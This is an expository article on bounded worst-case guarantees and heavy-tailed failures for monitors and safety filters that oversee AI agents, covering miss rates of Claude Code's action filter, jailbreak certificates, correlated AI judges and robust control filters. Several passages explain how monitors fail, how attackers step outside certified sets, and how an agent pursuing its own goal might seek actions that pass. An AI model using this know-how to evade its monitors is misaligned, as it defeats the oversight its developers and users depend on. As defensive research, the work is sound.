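# Worst-case guarantees over bounded uncertainty sets and heavy-tailed failures in AI oversight

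## What a bounded guarantee says, and what makes a tail heavy

A worst-case guarantee means that a system will not fail as long as the disturbances to it stay inside a set fixed in advance. Engineers have long used such guarantees in structural design and automatic control. Researchers now write them for software that oversees AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little human supervision. The guarantee's usefulness depends on how often real disturbances fall outside the set, and by how much. Both are harder to estimate when disturbances are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not negligibly rare, or when an adversary chooses them.

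### A monitor and its margin

Suppose an AI agent edits files and runs commands on a company's servers. A monitor scores the agent's inputs, outputs or actions and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, τ. A filter blocks or replaces an input, output or action before it takes effect. Either can fail by letting a dangerous case through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false block).

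Anthropic runs a filter like this in its coding agent, Claude Code. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reasons about those it flags. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. Adding the slower check cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The threshold τ of a scoring monitor involves the same tradeoff, since lowering it reduces misses but increases false blocks.

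Suppose a dangerous action, like deleting a production database, would normally score s, which is above τ. A disturbance is anything that pushes the system away from the case it was designed for, such as noise, model error, an unusual input or an attack. Let z be the amount by which the disturbance lowers the score. The score becomes s − z, and the monitor misses the deletion exactly when z is larger than s − τ. This difference, m = s − τ, is the margin, the largest disturbance the monitor can tolerate.

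### The proof and the containment claim

A worst-case guarantee for this monitor is a claim that it does not fail for any disturbance z in a specified uncertainty set U, such as all disturbances between 0 and r. The proof takes one line here, because the claim is true whenever r ≤ m. For larger systems the proof can be very hard, and a branch of mathematics called robust optimization deals with finding decisions that satisfy such guarantees. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2006), in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, describe the data in these problems as "uncertain but bounded" and specify that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside the set.

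So a safety claim of this kind has two parts. One is the proof that nothing in U causes a failure. The other is the claim that reality stays in U, which no amount of mathematics about U can settle. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the relation a formal shape for machines with sensors and controllers. They call a property proved about a model an abstract guarantee, and a property of the deployed machine in its surroundings an operational guarantee. An assumption joins them:

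(the model has the abstract guarantee) and (the assumption holds) ⇒ (the real system has the operational guarantee).

The monitor's guarantee assumes that z never exceeds r and that a disturbance lowers the score in the way the model describes. If either assumption fails, the deletion may still go through, even though the proof is correct. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers and found that authors were often vague about their assumptions on sensing and perception, and rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks at all.

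Such a gap can be mundane. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns enforceable commitments by AI agents, notes that a record of a payment within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives an example from driving. Researchers used a more realistic model to test a set of starting conditions that were safe according to a simplified model of adaptive cruise control. They found failures, concentrated in a small region near the set's boundary.

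In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tested the proof and the containment claim separately for three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text. They drew boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of known harmful prompts, then checked whether the score stays above the threshold everywhere in a box. Because the score rises with a weighted sum of the coordinates, they only had to check the corner where that sum is lowest. They found points below the threshold in all three classifiers, for every arrangement of boxes they tried, so the proof failed. To test containment, they measured how many harmful prompts kept back for testing fell inside the boxes. A single box contained 83% of them for the classifier built on the language model GPT-2, but only 23% for the one built on the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Using several boxes raised the Llama figure to at most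 28%, so even a successful proof for that classifier would have covered only about a quarter of the harmful prompts it had not seen.

One remedy is to bound the probability that the containment claim fails. *AI Harness* (2026) does this for AI agents. At each step, it defines the event that some assumption fails, such as a disturbance leaving its set, and puts an upper bound on the probability of that event given everything that has happened so far. The bound needs outside justification, and a frequency from one finite experiment is not enough. Small bounds also add up over a long run. If the chance of a disturbance leaving its set is at most one in 100,000 per step, the chance of this happening at least once in 10,000 steps could be as high as 10%.

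### Support, quantile and tail average

The support of a random quantity is the set of values it can take. A support assumption is the assumption that this set is bounded and known. If it is true of z, a designer can guarantee containment by choosing a U that contains the whole support. Even then, the bound may be of little use. For example, a score that runs from 0 to 1 can never fall by more than 1, so its disturbances have bounded support, but the margin is smaller than the largest possible fall, so the bound gives no protection.

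When part of the support lies outside U, both the probability of landing there and the distance from U matter. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) defines two measures that recur in the literature. The quantile at tail level β is the smallest level that the quantity exceeds with probability at most β; with β = 0.01, about one disturbance in a hundred is larger. The tail average, or CVaR (conditional value at risk), is the mean of the worst fraction β of outcomes. Two monitors can have the same 1% quantile and very different tail averages, because the quantile marks only where the worst 1% begins.

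### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) for large x. In a light tail it falls exponentially or faster. The exponential distribution, with P(X > x) = e^(−λx), is the standard case. In a heavy tail it falls like a power of x. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, where

P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^γ for x ≥ x₀.

The exponent γ is the tail index, and the smaller it is, the heavier the tail. Only the far end of a distribution has to behave this way. Deo's general condition amounts to requiring that P(X > cx)/P(X > x) approach c^(−γ) as x grows, for any positive c. (Many textbooks use "heavy" more broadly, for any tail that falls more slowly than an exponential one.)

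Neither tail has an end, so no bounded U contains all of either distribution. In practice, they differ in how much a wider margin helps. Doubling the margin under the exponential distribution squares the probability of a miss, so one in a thousand becomes one in a million. Under a power law with γ = 2, doubling it only divides the probability by four.

Heavy tails can also leave ordinary averages without a finite value. For a quantity that is never negative, the mean equals the area under the tail curve. For the Pareto distribution this gives

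E[X] = x₀ + ∫ (x₀/x)^γ dx, with the integral running from x₀ to infinity.

If γ is above 1, the integral is x₀/(γ − 1) and the mean is γx₀/(γ − 1). If γ equals 1, the integral up to a large value T is x₀ ln(T/x₀), which grows without limit as T increases. If γ is below 1, the integral grows faster, in proportion to T^(1−γ). The distribution therefore has no finite mean when γ is at most 1.

The variance is finite only if the mean of X², which is the integral of 2x·P(X > x), is finite. Past x₀ the integrand is proportional to x^(1−γ), so the integral is finite only when the index γ is greater than 2. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) states the general rule that the mean of X^k exists only for k < γ.

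None of this is obvious from a log of past disturbances, because any finite list of numbers has a finite average, but that average may not converge as the list grows.

### How far past the margin

The mean overshoot past a level m is the average amount by which a quantity exceeds m, counting only the occasions on which it does:

E[X − m | X > m] = (area under the tail beyond m) / P(X > m).

For the exponential distribution, the mean overshoot past a level m equals 1/λ whatever m is, so raising the margin makes breaches rarer without changing their average depth. For a Pareto distribution with γ above 1 and m no lower than x₀, the mean overshoot equals m/(γ − 1), which grows in proportion to m. Raising the margin still makes breaches rarer, but the remaining ones are deeper on average. For a quantity with a continuous distribution, the tail average is the quantile plus the mean overshoot past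 it, so the gap between the two is constant in the exponential case and grows in proportion to the quantile in the Pareto case.

| Tail | If 1 in 1,000 exceed x, the share exceeding 2x | Mean overshoot past m | Tail average when the quantile is v | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/λ | v + 1/λ | finite |
| Pareto, γ = 3 | 1 in 8,000 | m/2 | 1.5v | finite |
| Pareto, γ = 1.5 | about 1 in 2,800 | 2m | 3v | infinite |
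| Pareto, γ = 1 | 1 in 2,000 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

*A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) studies plots of the overshoots in a sample against the level. With independent draws from one heavy-tailed distribution and γ above 1, the suitably scaled plot approaches a fixed straight line as the sample grows. With γ below 1 it approaches a random curve, so two equally large samples from the same distribution can produce different plots, however large they are.

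How far z exceeds m matters only if the damage from a miss grows with the overshoot. Otherwise, only the frequency of misses matters. People disagree about whether a guarantee should limit the frequency of misses or their severity.

### Three ways out of the set

A disturbance may fall outside U because the distribution that the designer studied has produced a rare, large value, with no change in the system or its surroundings. An agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, one of Anthropic's examples of an honest mistake, could produce such a case. The chance of a miss is then P(z > m), and quantiles and tail indices apply directly.

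When the kind of cases changes, the old distribution no longer describes the new ones. Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as their example of an assumption, meaning that what the system meets in operation follows the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate it. Without that assumption, a tail estimated last year may have little bearing on this year's misses. Anthropic's filter, for example, missed 17% of the real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside. If the dangerous actions in a deployment changed from one kind to the other, the miss rate could change threefold with no change to the filter.

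An opponent may also choose the disturbance. Someone might plant instructions on a web page to hijack the agent, or the agent might pursue a goal of its own and look for actions that will pass. P(z > m) then has no fixed value to estimate, because if any disturbance larger than m is within reach, an opponent who knows about it can use it every time. Testing against attackers helps, but the measured rate applies only to the attacks in the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks on the Claude Code filter, and the miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the filter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cautions against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The miss rate could also be higher against a cleverer attacker.

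Designers can sometimes remove a disturbance instead of bounding it. Anthropic strips the agent's own prose from what the filter reads, so the agent cannot use it to persuade the filter to approve an action, and containment holds by construction for that one channel. Most channels have to stay open, and the literature offers four approaches for those. Designers can choose a bounded set U and prove that no disturbance inside it causes a failure. They can use a chance constraint, which requires that the probability of failure be at most α. If they do not trust any single distribution, they can choose a decision that holds up under the worst distribution in a collection called an ambiguity set. Or they can measure the tail by estimating γ from the largest recorded disturbances and extrapolating to sizes not yet observed.

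## The first view: cover every disturbance inside a bounded set

A designer who can prove that no disturbance in U causes a failure does not need to know any probabilities. The guarantee holds whether large disturbances in U are rare or common, whether they arrive singly or in runs, and even if an opponent who has studied the monitor picks every one of them. It also holds if the disturbances follow a power law up to the edge of U. The proof applies to the ten-thousandth step as much as to the first, provided that the disturbances are still in U.

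This idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed around the middle of the twentieth century that a decision maker should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. His maximin rule models uncertainty as an opponent who moves second and always picks the most damaging state of the world. The rule would forbid almost any action if it covered every conceivable state. Robust optimization, which developed as a discipline from the 1970s, applies the rule only to a chosen set of states, so the choice of set determines both how much protection a decision has and how much performance it gives up.

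### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

Suppose a monitor averages the scores of n separate checks, and each check can be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction. Let eᵢ be the error of check i as a fraction of that maximum, so that it lies between −1 and 1, with positive values lowering the score. The average then falls by z = (10/n)(e₁ + … + eₙ), and the monitor misses a dangerous action when z exceeds the margin m. A robust constraint rules this out for a whole set of errors at once:

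(10/n)(e₁ + … + eₙ) ≤ m for every (e₁, …, eₙ) in U.

That is an infinite number of inequalities, but the designer only has to check the worst point of U. Where that point lies depends on the shape of the set.

A box allows each error any value between −1 and 1, whatever the others are. In the worst case all of them equal 1, so the monitor needs a margin of 10 points. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a paper on structural collapse, ranks the box as the most conservative of the usual sets because it ignores any correlation between the errors. But if a designer knows only the range of each error, the box is the only set that comes with a probability guarantee, according to *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015). Smaller sets need more information, such as a bound on the variance or the knowledge that the distribution is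 symmetric.

An ellipsoid cuts off the corners of the box, where many errors are at their maximum together. In its simplest form, it requires e₁² + … + eₙ² ≤ Ω². At the worst point in this set, every error equals Ω/√n, which lowers the average by 10Ω/√n points. A designer can stretch the ellipsoid to reflect errors of different sizes or tilt it to reflect known correlations.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budget set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Each error still lies between −1 and 1, but the absolute values of the errors may add up to at most Γ, so at most Γ errors can reach their maximum size. When Γ = n, the set is the same as the box. The worst fall in the average is 10Γ/n points. Because a budget set has flat faces, a linear problem stays linear when the designer protects it against every error in the set, whereas using an ellipsoid makes the problem harder to solve.

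Bertsimas and Sim also showed how to choose Γ. If the errors are independent, symmetric about zero and bounded by 1, a decision that satisfies the robust constraint for the budget set violates the actual constraint with probability at most exp(−Γ²/2n). For the averaging monitor the proof is short. With a margin of 10Γ/n, a miss requires the errors to add up to more than Γ. For any positive t,

P(e₁ + … + eₙ > Γ) ≤ exp(−tΓ) · E[exp(te₁)] · … · E[exp(teₙ)].

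Each expectation is at most exp(t²/2) for a symmetric error between −1 and 1. Setting t = Γ/n then gives the bound.

With 100 checks and a target of one miss in a thousand, Γ must be √(200 · ln 1000), or about 37. The monitor needs a margin of only 3.7 points, compared with 10 for the box. An ellipsoid with Ω = 3.7 gives the same result here, since the corresponding bound in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) is exp(−Ω²/2).

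### When the errors move together

The proof uses independence when it replaces the expectation of a product with a product of expectations. Suppose instead that all 100 checks make the same error, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each error is still symmetric and bounded, but the errors now add up to either 100 or −100, so the monitor with a margin of 3.7 points misses half the time.

| Set | Margin needed for 100 checks | Miss probability, errors independent and symmetric | Miss probability, all errors equal to +1 or all to −1 |
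|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 3.7 | 3.7 points | at most 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Budget, Γ = 37 | 3.7 points | at most 0.001 | 0.5 |

When every error is +1 or −1, the absolute values always add up to 100, so the errors always lie outside the budget set. If the errors are independent, the true miss probability is still only about one in 10,000, because positive and negative errors cancel. Someone who sets Γ to 37 is relying on this cancellation and has not covered every disturbance, as the box does.

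Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021), in *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, derived bounds under weaker assumptions. Without independence, the bound for the budget set becomes exp(−Γ²/2n²), which is 0.93 for this monitor and so practically useless. They also derived a bound that does not require light tails, only a mean of zero and a limit on the variances and covariances. If the errors are uncorrelated with variance at most 1, the miss probability is at most 1/(1 + Γ²/n), or about 7% here, and this bound shrinks only as a power of Γ. Errors with a tail index of 2 or less have no finite variance, so even this bound does not apply.

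Independence is hard to achieve with AI monitors. Researchers have mostly studied this with AI judges, language models that grade the outputs of other models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Its accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent judges would have achieved, and it did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds and found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between their errors. The average correlation was 0.24 for different models in the same collection.

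Even a correlation of 0.24 invalidates the calculation above. If 100 errors of +1 or −1 had that correlation pairwise, the standard deviation of their sum would be about 50, instead of 10 for independent errors, so a sum above 37 would not be unusual.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among individually accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability rises. Monitors that read an agent's actions might behave differently from judges that grade answers, but a designer who wants to use the smaller margin would have to show that they do.

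### A filter that plans for the worst case

The averaging monitor evaluates one action at a time, but some failures develop over several actions that each look harmless. Control engineers have built filters for these failures, and *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) adapts the design to generative AI. Its filter has a monitor that evaluates whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that supplies recovery actions, and a rule for intervening. Existing guardrails for language models typically only detect problems and don't specify what the system should do next.

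For example, an agent might rent cloud servers from a prepaid account. Each server costs $10 an hour, and the disturbance is a surcharge of up to $2 per server per hour. Every hour the agent chooses how many servers to run in the next hour, but it must still pay for those already running.

The failure set contains every state in which the balance is below zero. Keeping out of it requires some foresight, because an agent with $50 and five running servers has money in the account and may already be unable to avoid an overdraft. The designer therefore computes a safety value, which is the lowest balance that the account could reach if the agent acted as safely as possible and the disturbance were as bad as possible. With balance x and k servers running, the safest course is to order no servers for the next hour. The worst bill is 12k, so the safety value is

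V = x − 12k.

The filter therefore approves the agent's request for k′ servers in the next hour when x − 12k − 12k′ ≥ 0, and otherwise reduces k′ to the largest number that satisfies the inequality. With $200 and five servers running, V is $140 and the filter allows up to 11 servers in the next hour.

If V is at least zero now, the account never goes below zero. This hour's bill is at most 12k, so V next hour is at least x − 12k − 12k′, which the rule keeps at zero or above. The filter can always find an acceptable k′, because k′ = 0 passes whenever V ≥ 0. V therefore never becomes negative, and since the balance is never lower than V, the account stays out of the failure set. Control theorists call the set of states with V ≥ 0 invariant, because the system cannot leave it. The proof assumes that the surcharge never exceeds $2, that the filter knows the balance and the number of servers,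 and that V was not negative at the start.

For most systems, the safety value is harder to write down. Reachability analysis computes it numerically by working backwards from the failure set, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at fewer than six variables. The usual alternative is a barrier function, h, which is zero or positive on the states where the designer wants the system to stay. h must satisfy a condition on how fast it can fall, but it need not equal the exact safety value.

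Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, state the condition for a linear system with state x, command u and a disturbance whose size is at most a known constant d̄:

∇h(x)·(Ax + Bu) − d̄‖∇h(x)‖ ≥ −α(h(x)).

The first term is the rate at which h changes without disturbance. The second subtracts the most that a disturbance of size d̄ could lower that rate. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h may fall while the system is well inside the safe region but not when it reaches the boundary. Of the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the requested command. If there is always such a command, and the filter's commands vary smoothly enough with the state, no disturbance within d̄ can push the system out of the safe region.

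The system also keeps moving while the filter computes, so a command that was safe for the state at the start of the calculation may be unsafe by the time it takes effect. Ogri and colleagues deal with this by tightening the inequality and starting each calculation early enough that the old command remains safe until the new one is ready. Their proof therefore needs a limit on the delay as well as on the disturbance.

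### Limiting the total effort

A bound on each disturbance allows the worst one to occur at every step. If disturbances come in short bursts, as heavy-tailed ones tend to, the designer has to set the bound at the peak of a burst and then plan for disturbances of that size at every step.

*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) instead limits the total effort of the disturbances over time, where a disturbance's effort could be, for example, its absolute size. The safety value becomes J, the smallest total effort that could cause a failure while the fallback policy is in control. The simplest version of the filter lets the system continue its task while J is above a chosen budget D, and switches to the fallback otherwise.

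The proof is by contradiction. Suppose J starts at or above D and a disturbance with total effort below D causes a failure. J is zero at the failure, so if J varies continuously, there was a last moment when it equalled D. The fallback was in control from then on, so by the definition of J, the failure required at least D of further effort. The total effort was therefore at least D, which contradicts the assumption.

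In the server example, the effort could be the total surcharge in dollars, assumed to be less than $40. The filter then doesn't have to allow for a surcharge on every bill, so it can approve k′ servers when x − 10k − 10k′ is at least the unused part of the $40. Any surcharge reduces the balance and the unused part by the same amount, so the inequality still holds. Starting from $200 and five servers, this rule allows 11 servers, and the account can absorb a sudden surcharge of $7 per server, or $35 in all. A filter that bounds each surcharge would need a bound of $7 to cover the same event, and could then allow only six servers. But small surcharges can exceed the $40 limit if they persist. An extra $1 on each of 11 servers would do so in four hours.

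In one simulation by So and colleagues, brief pushes exceeded the limit that conventional robust filters were designed for, although the total stayed within D. The conventional filters allowed collisions, but the new one did not. In another simulation, a robot had to cross a crowd of faster-moving agents. Filters with a small bound on each disturbance were not robust enough, and those with a large bound limited the robot's progress. The new filter balanced safety and progress better than any of them. However, the theorem concerns the exact J, and So and colleagues approximated J with reinforcement learning, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to the filter they ran.

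### Counting edits to a text

Disturbances to text are usually measured by counting edits. The uncertainty set contains every text that an attacker could produce from a harmful prompt by changing at most d characters or tokens (words or pieces of words). A certificate is a proof that the filter still catches all of them.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use a method that hides most of the text. In outline, the filter makes many copies of a prompt, each showing only a few randomly chosen tokens, judges every copy separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose that the attacker can change d of n tokens and each copy shows k. The share of possible copies that show at least one changed token is

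Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The attack has no effect on the other copies. If the filter would flag a share p of the copies of the original prompt, it must therefore flag at least p − Δ after the attack. The margin is p − ½, and the certificate holds whenever Δ is smaller than that.

For a prompt of 100 tokens with 20 visible in each copy and p = 0.95, the margin is 0.45. Changing two tokens gives Δ = 0.36, which is within the margin, but changing three gives 0.49, which exceeds it. Showing only five tokens would extend the certificate to 11 changes if p stayed at 0.95, but a dangerous request is hard to recognize from five tokens. Cheng and colleagues trained the model to cope better with missing tokens. In their tests on Llama-3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the system kept 94.1% of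 its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defenses that alter individual characters. The 1.2% was measured on particular attacks, whereas the certificate covers any attack that changes at most d tokens.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defense that also alters characters, came with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the certificate assumes an attack string stops working once k or more of its characters change, so the uncertainty set consists of attacks that are fragile in this way. If each random copy has an 80% chance of containing at least k changes to the attack string, a majority of 11 copies will defeat such an attack with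 probability 98.8%.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested that assumption on two kinds of attack, one that searches for effective strings of characters and one that rewrites the request in ordinary language. The attacks' success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, without suddenly dropping to zero. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. With ε = 0.1, the defense's possible failure rate in the example rises from 1.2% to 5.8%.

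Certificates against edits have become more practical in the past year or so, but the distance they use still has little to do with meaning. A paraphrase or translation can change every token of a request without changing its purpose, so an attacker who is free to rewrite the prompt is not confined to the set that the certificate covers.

### Justifying the set

Critics of bounded sets argue that designers must choose between a set they cannot justify and one too large to be useful. Control theorists Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025) make this point in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*. They consider robust filters suitable when the support of the disturbance is bounded and the designer can estimate it tightly. Otherwise, they write, such filters tend to be inapplicable or overly conservative, and the paper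 instead limits the probability of failure.

The difficulty is greater when a system's internal states have no physical meaning. An engineer can set a bound on wind speed more easily than on an error in a neural network's representation of a scene. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, faced this problem with a robot arm that predicts the results of its actions from camera images. If the set included physically impossible predictions, the filter rejected safe actions. They built a set from the model's own uncertainty, removed states unlike anything in its training data, and used recorded movements to choose the set's size. In their hardware tests, a filter based on this set reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The set had a principled basis and was small enough to be useful, but its justification depends on the recorded movements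 being representative of future ones.

Developers of self-driving vehicles instead define an operational design domain, which is a list of the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as types of road, speeds and weather. The vehicle has to notice when it is leaving the domain, for example because it has started to snow, and then stop or hand over control. The same approach can make some assumptions about AI agents true by design. The owner of the cloud account could sign a contract that caps the surcharge at $2, or allow the agent to use only servers with a fixed price. The containment claim would then rest on something that an outsider can inspect. DNV similarly considers conditional evidence valuable when its assumptions are explicit enough for others to examine, challenge and update.

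This answer is convincing for conditions that someone can control or measure in time, such as prices, permissions and the number of steps an agent takes. The distance between a prompt and the nearest harmful request is not such a condition, because the filter receives only the altered text and has no original to compare it with. If an attacker makes 40 changes and the certificate covers only two, the filter gives no warning.

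Some filters can also steer a system back after it has left its safe set. Wabersich and colleagues designed one, but their proof guarantees recovery only if the system is still inside a second, larger set.

Suppose the server agent, under the original rule, has gone up to 11 servers and has $150 left. The guarantee covers surcharges of up to $2 per server. If the surcharge is $3, the bill is $143, which leaves $7 in the account. If it is $4, the bill is $154 and the account is overdrawn. The theorem doesn't apply to either case because both surcharges exceed $2.

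## The second view: limit the probability of failure

A worst-case theorem gives no failure rate for disturbances outside its set. A designer who cannot justify any bounded set can instead impose a chance constraint, as Teuwen and colleagues do, and show that the probability of failure is at most a chosen α, such as one in a thousand.

Stated failure rates are common in engineering and finance, and *Optimization Under Rare Events* (Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart, 2024) gives several examples. Investment-grade bond portfolios have a default rate of about one in 10,000, and the limit for ultra-reliable 5G networks is one in 100,000. The European Union wants power reserves to fall short at most once in 20 years, which is less than one hour in 100,000. The limit in bridge and aircraft design is sometimes one in a billion.

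### Single and joint constraints

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper set out chance-constrained programming in a 1959 paper. Let x be the decision, c(x) its cost, and g(x, z) a function that is positive when disturbance z causes a failure. The problem is to minimize c(x) subject to

P(g(x, z) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α.

For the monitor, x is the margin m and g is z − m, so the constraint becomes P(z > m) ≤ α. The smallest margin that satisfies it is the (1 − α) quantile of z.

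A joint chance constraint covers several requirements at once:

P(g₁(x, z) ≤ 0, …, g_K(x, z) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α.

Limiting the probability that any requirement fails to α is stricter than giving each requirement its own limit of α. If 20 requirements each fail with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 0.02. A designer who wants 0.001 overall can allow each requirement 0.00005, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This split is safe however the failures depend on one another, but it can be stricter than necessary. If all 20 requirements always fail together, the overall failure rate is also 0.00005, which is 20 times lower than the designer needed.

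The problem is easy when there is only one margin to choose, but with many decisions it is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### Enforcing the constraint on sampled cases

The scenario method, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, replaces the probability with a list of examples. The designer draws N disturbances and finds the cheapest decision that doesn't fail on any of them. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, give a standard version of the guarantee. Let n be the number of decision variables and κ the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. If

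N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/κ) + n),

then with probability at least 1 − κ, the decision fails at a rate of at most α. The theorem assumes that the draws are independent and come from the distribution that the system will face, and that g is convex in x. It does not assume anything about the tail.

For a single margin, the proof is short. The method sets m to the largest of the N sampled disturbances. The failure rate can exceed α only if all N draws fall below the true quantile, which has probability (1 − α)^N for a continuous distribution. With α = 0.001 and κ = 0.01, 4,603 draws are enough. The general formula sacrifices some precision for simplicity and requires 11,211. (Conformal calibration also works from the ranks of past cases, and needs only exchangeability.)

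The guarantee holds for both light and heavy tails, but under a heavy tail the margin exceeds the true quantile by more and varies more between samples. Suppose the designer takes 11,211 draws to certify a rate of 0.001. With an exponential tail, the margin is between 1.2 and 1.7 times the true quantile in 80% of samples. With a Pareto tail and γ = 2, it is between 2.2 and 10.3 times the true quantile in 80% of samples. Two teams with the same amount of data could therefore build very different monitors that both satisfy the constraint.

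Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for linear problems where the aim is to maximize profit, more data does not remove this difference. As the number of samples grows, the suitably rescaled scenario solution converges to a fixed optimum under light tails but stays random under power-law tails. If the designer uses Calafiore and Campi's original sample size, which grows slightly faster than 1/α, the profit under power-law tails shrinks toward zero as a share of what the chance constraint would allow.

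### Why N samples stop at about 1/N

A monitor that has caught all of 1,000 dangerous test cases may still have a miss rate of one in 1,000. A monitor with that miss rate would catch all 1,000 with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. To rule out a miss rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3/p cases without a miss, so 1,000 such cases rule out miss rates above roughly 0.3%.

No statistical method can avoid this problem without a further assumption. If we take any distribution of disturbances and move a probability of 1/(2N) to a disturbance large enough to defeat the monitor, about 61% of samples of size N will contain no trace of the change. Nobody can tell from such a sample which of the two distributions produced it.

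In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy (2025) test an optimizer that ignores the limit. They drew 1,000 samples of demand at 30 distribution centres and looked for the cheapest supply plan that fell short in at most a fraction α of the samples. They then measured the plan's true failure rate, and repeated the experiment 32 times.

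With light-tailed demand and one joint constraint for all the centres, a target failure rate of one in 1,000 gave an actual rate of 3.2%, and every target from one in 2,000 down to one in 100,000 gave 3.0%. For any target below one in 1,000, the plan must not fail on any sample, so lowering the target further changes nothing. The cheapest such plan stocks each centre for the largest demand in its sample. A new demand at any one centre exceeds that level with probability 1/1,001, so the chance that at least one of the 30 centres runs short is about 3%.

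With power-law demand, the rate levelled off at 0.4% to 0.5%. That version had a separate constraint for each centre instead of a joint one, so the result does not mean that heavy tails are easier.

Extrapolating from more frequent failures can produce decisions with failure rates far below 1/N, but it requires an assumption about the tail. Deo and Murthy caution that certifying such a rate with high confidence would require much stronger assumptions.

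### What reliability costs

Making failures rarer usually costs money, and the tail determines how much. Suppose that protection against disturbances t times larger costs t^r times as much. For stocks and capacities r is 1, since a warehouse that expects twice the demand needs twice the stock. If a disturbance twice as large takes four times the resources, r is 2. (In investment problems r can be −1, because an investor who wants to withstand losses twice as large has to halve the risky holdings.)

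When r is positive, a budget B buys a margin proportional to B^(1/r). Under a power law, P(z > m) is proportional to m^(−γ), so the failure probability is proportional to B^(−γ/r). Doubling the budget divides it by

2^(γ/r).

For a light tail of the form P(z > x) = exp(−λx^b), the exponent b is 1 for the exponential distribution, and the normal distribution behaves approximately like b = 2. Doubling the budget multiplies x^b by 2^(b/r), so a failure probability of α becomes

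α^(2^(b/r)).

| Tail | Budget increase to go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, r = 1 | The same, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 times | 4 times |
| Pareto, γ = 3 | 10 times | 100 times |
| Pareto, γ = 2 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Pareto, γ = 1.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Deo and Murthy prove this law for the cheapest decision in problems with many variables, in the limit as α goes to zero. They define r so that if decision x is safe against a set of disturbances, then t^r·x is safe against the same set enlarged t times. They assume that costs scale with the decision and that the joint distribution has a regular tail of one of the two kinds. In their simulations with 50 distribution centres, costs grew at the predicted rates for several distributions, including a Pareto distribution with γ = 3.

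The growth rate depends on the tails of the individual disturbances, not on the dependence between disturbances. A designer who misjudges the dependence will therefore misjudge the cost by at most a constant factor, however small α becomes. But the resulting decision can still violate the constraint, so this bound is more reassuring to someone planning a budget than to someone relying on a panel of correlated AI judges.

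The law also may not hold for a scoring monitor, where a wider margin means more false blocks. There is no particular reason to expect false blocks to rise as a fixed power of the margin, and a score between 0 and 1 limits the margin that any threshold can provide.

### Getting by with fewer samples

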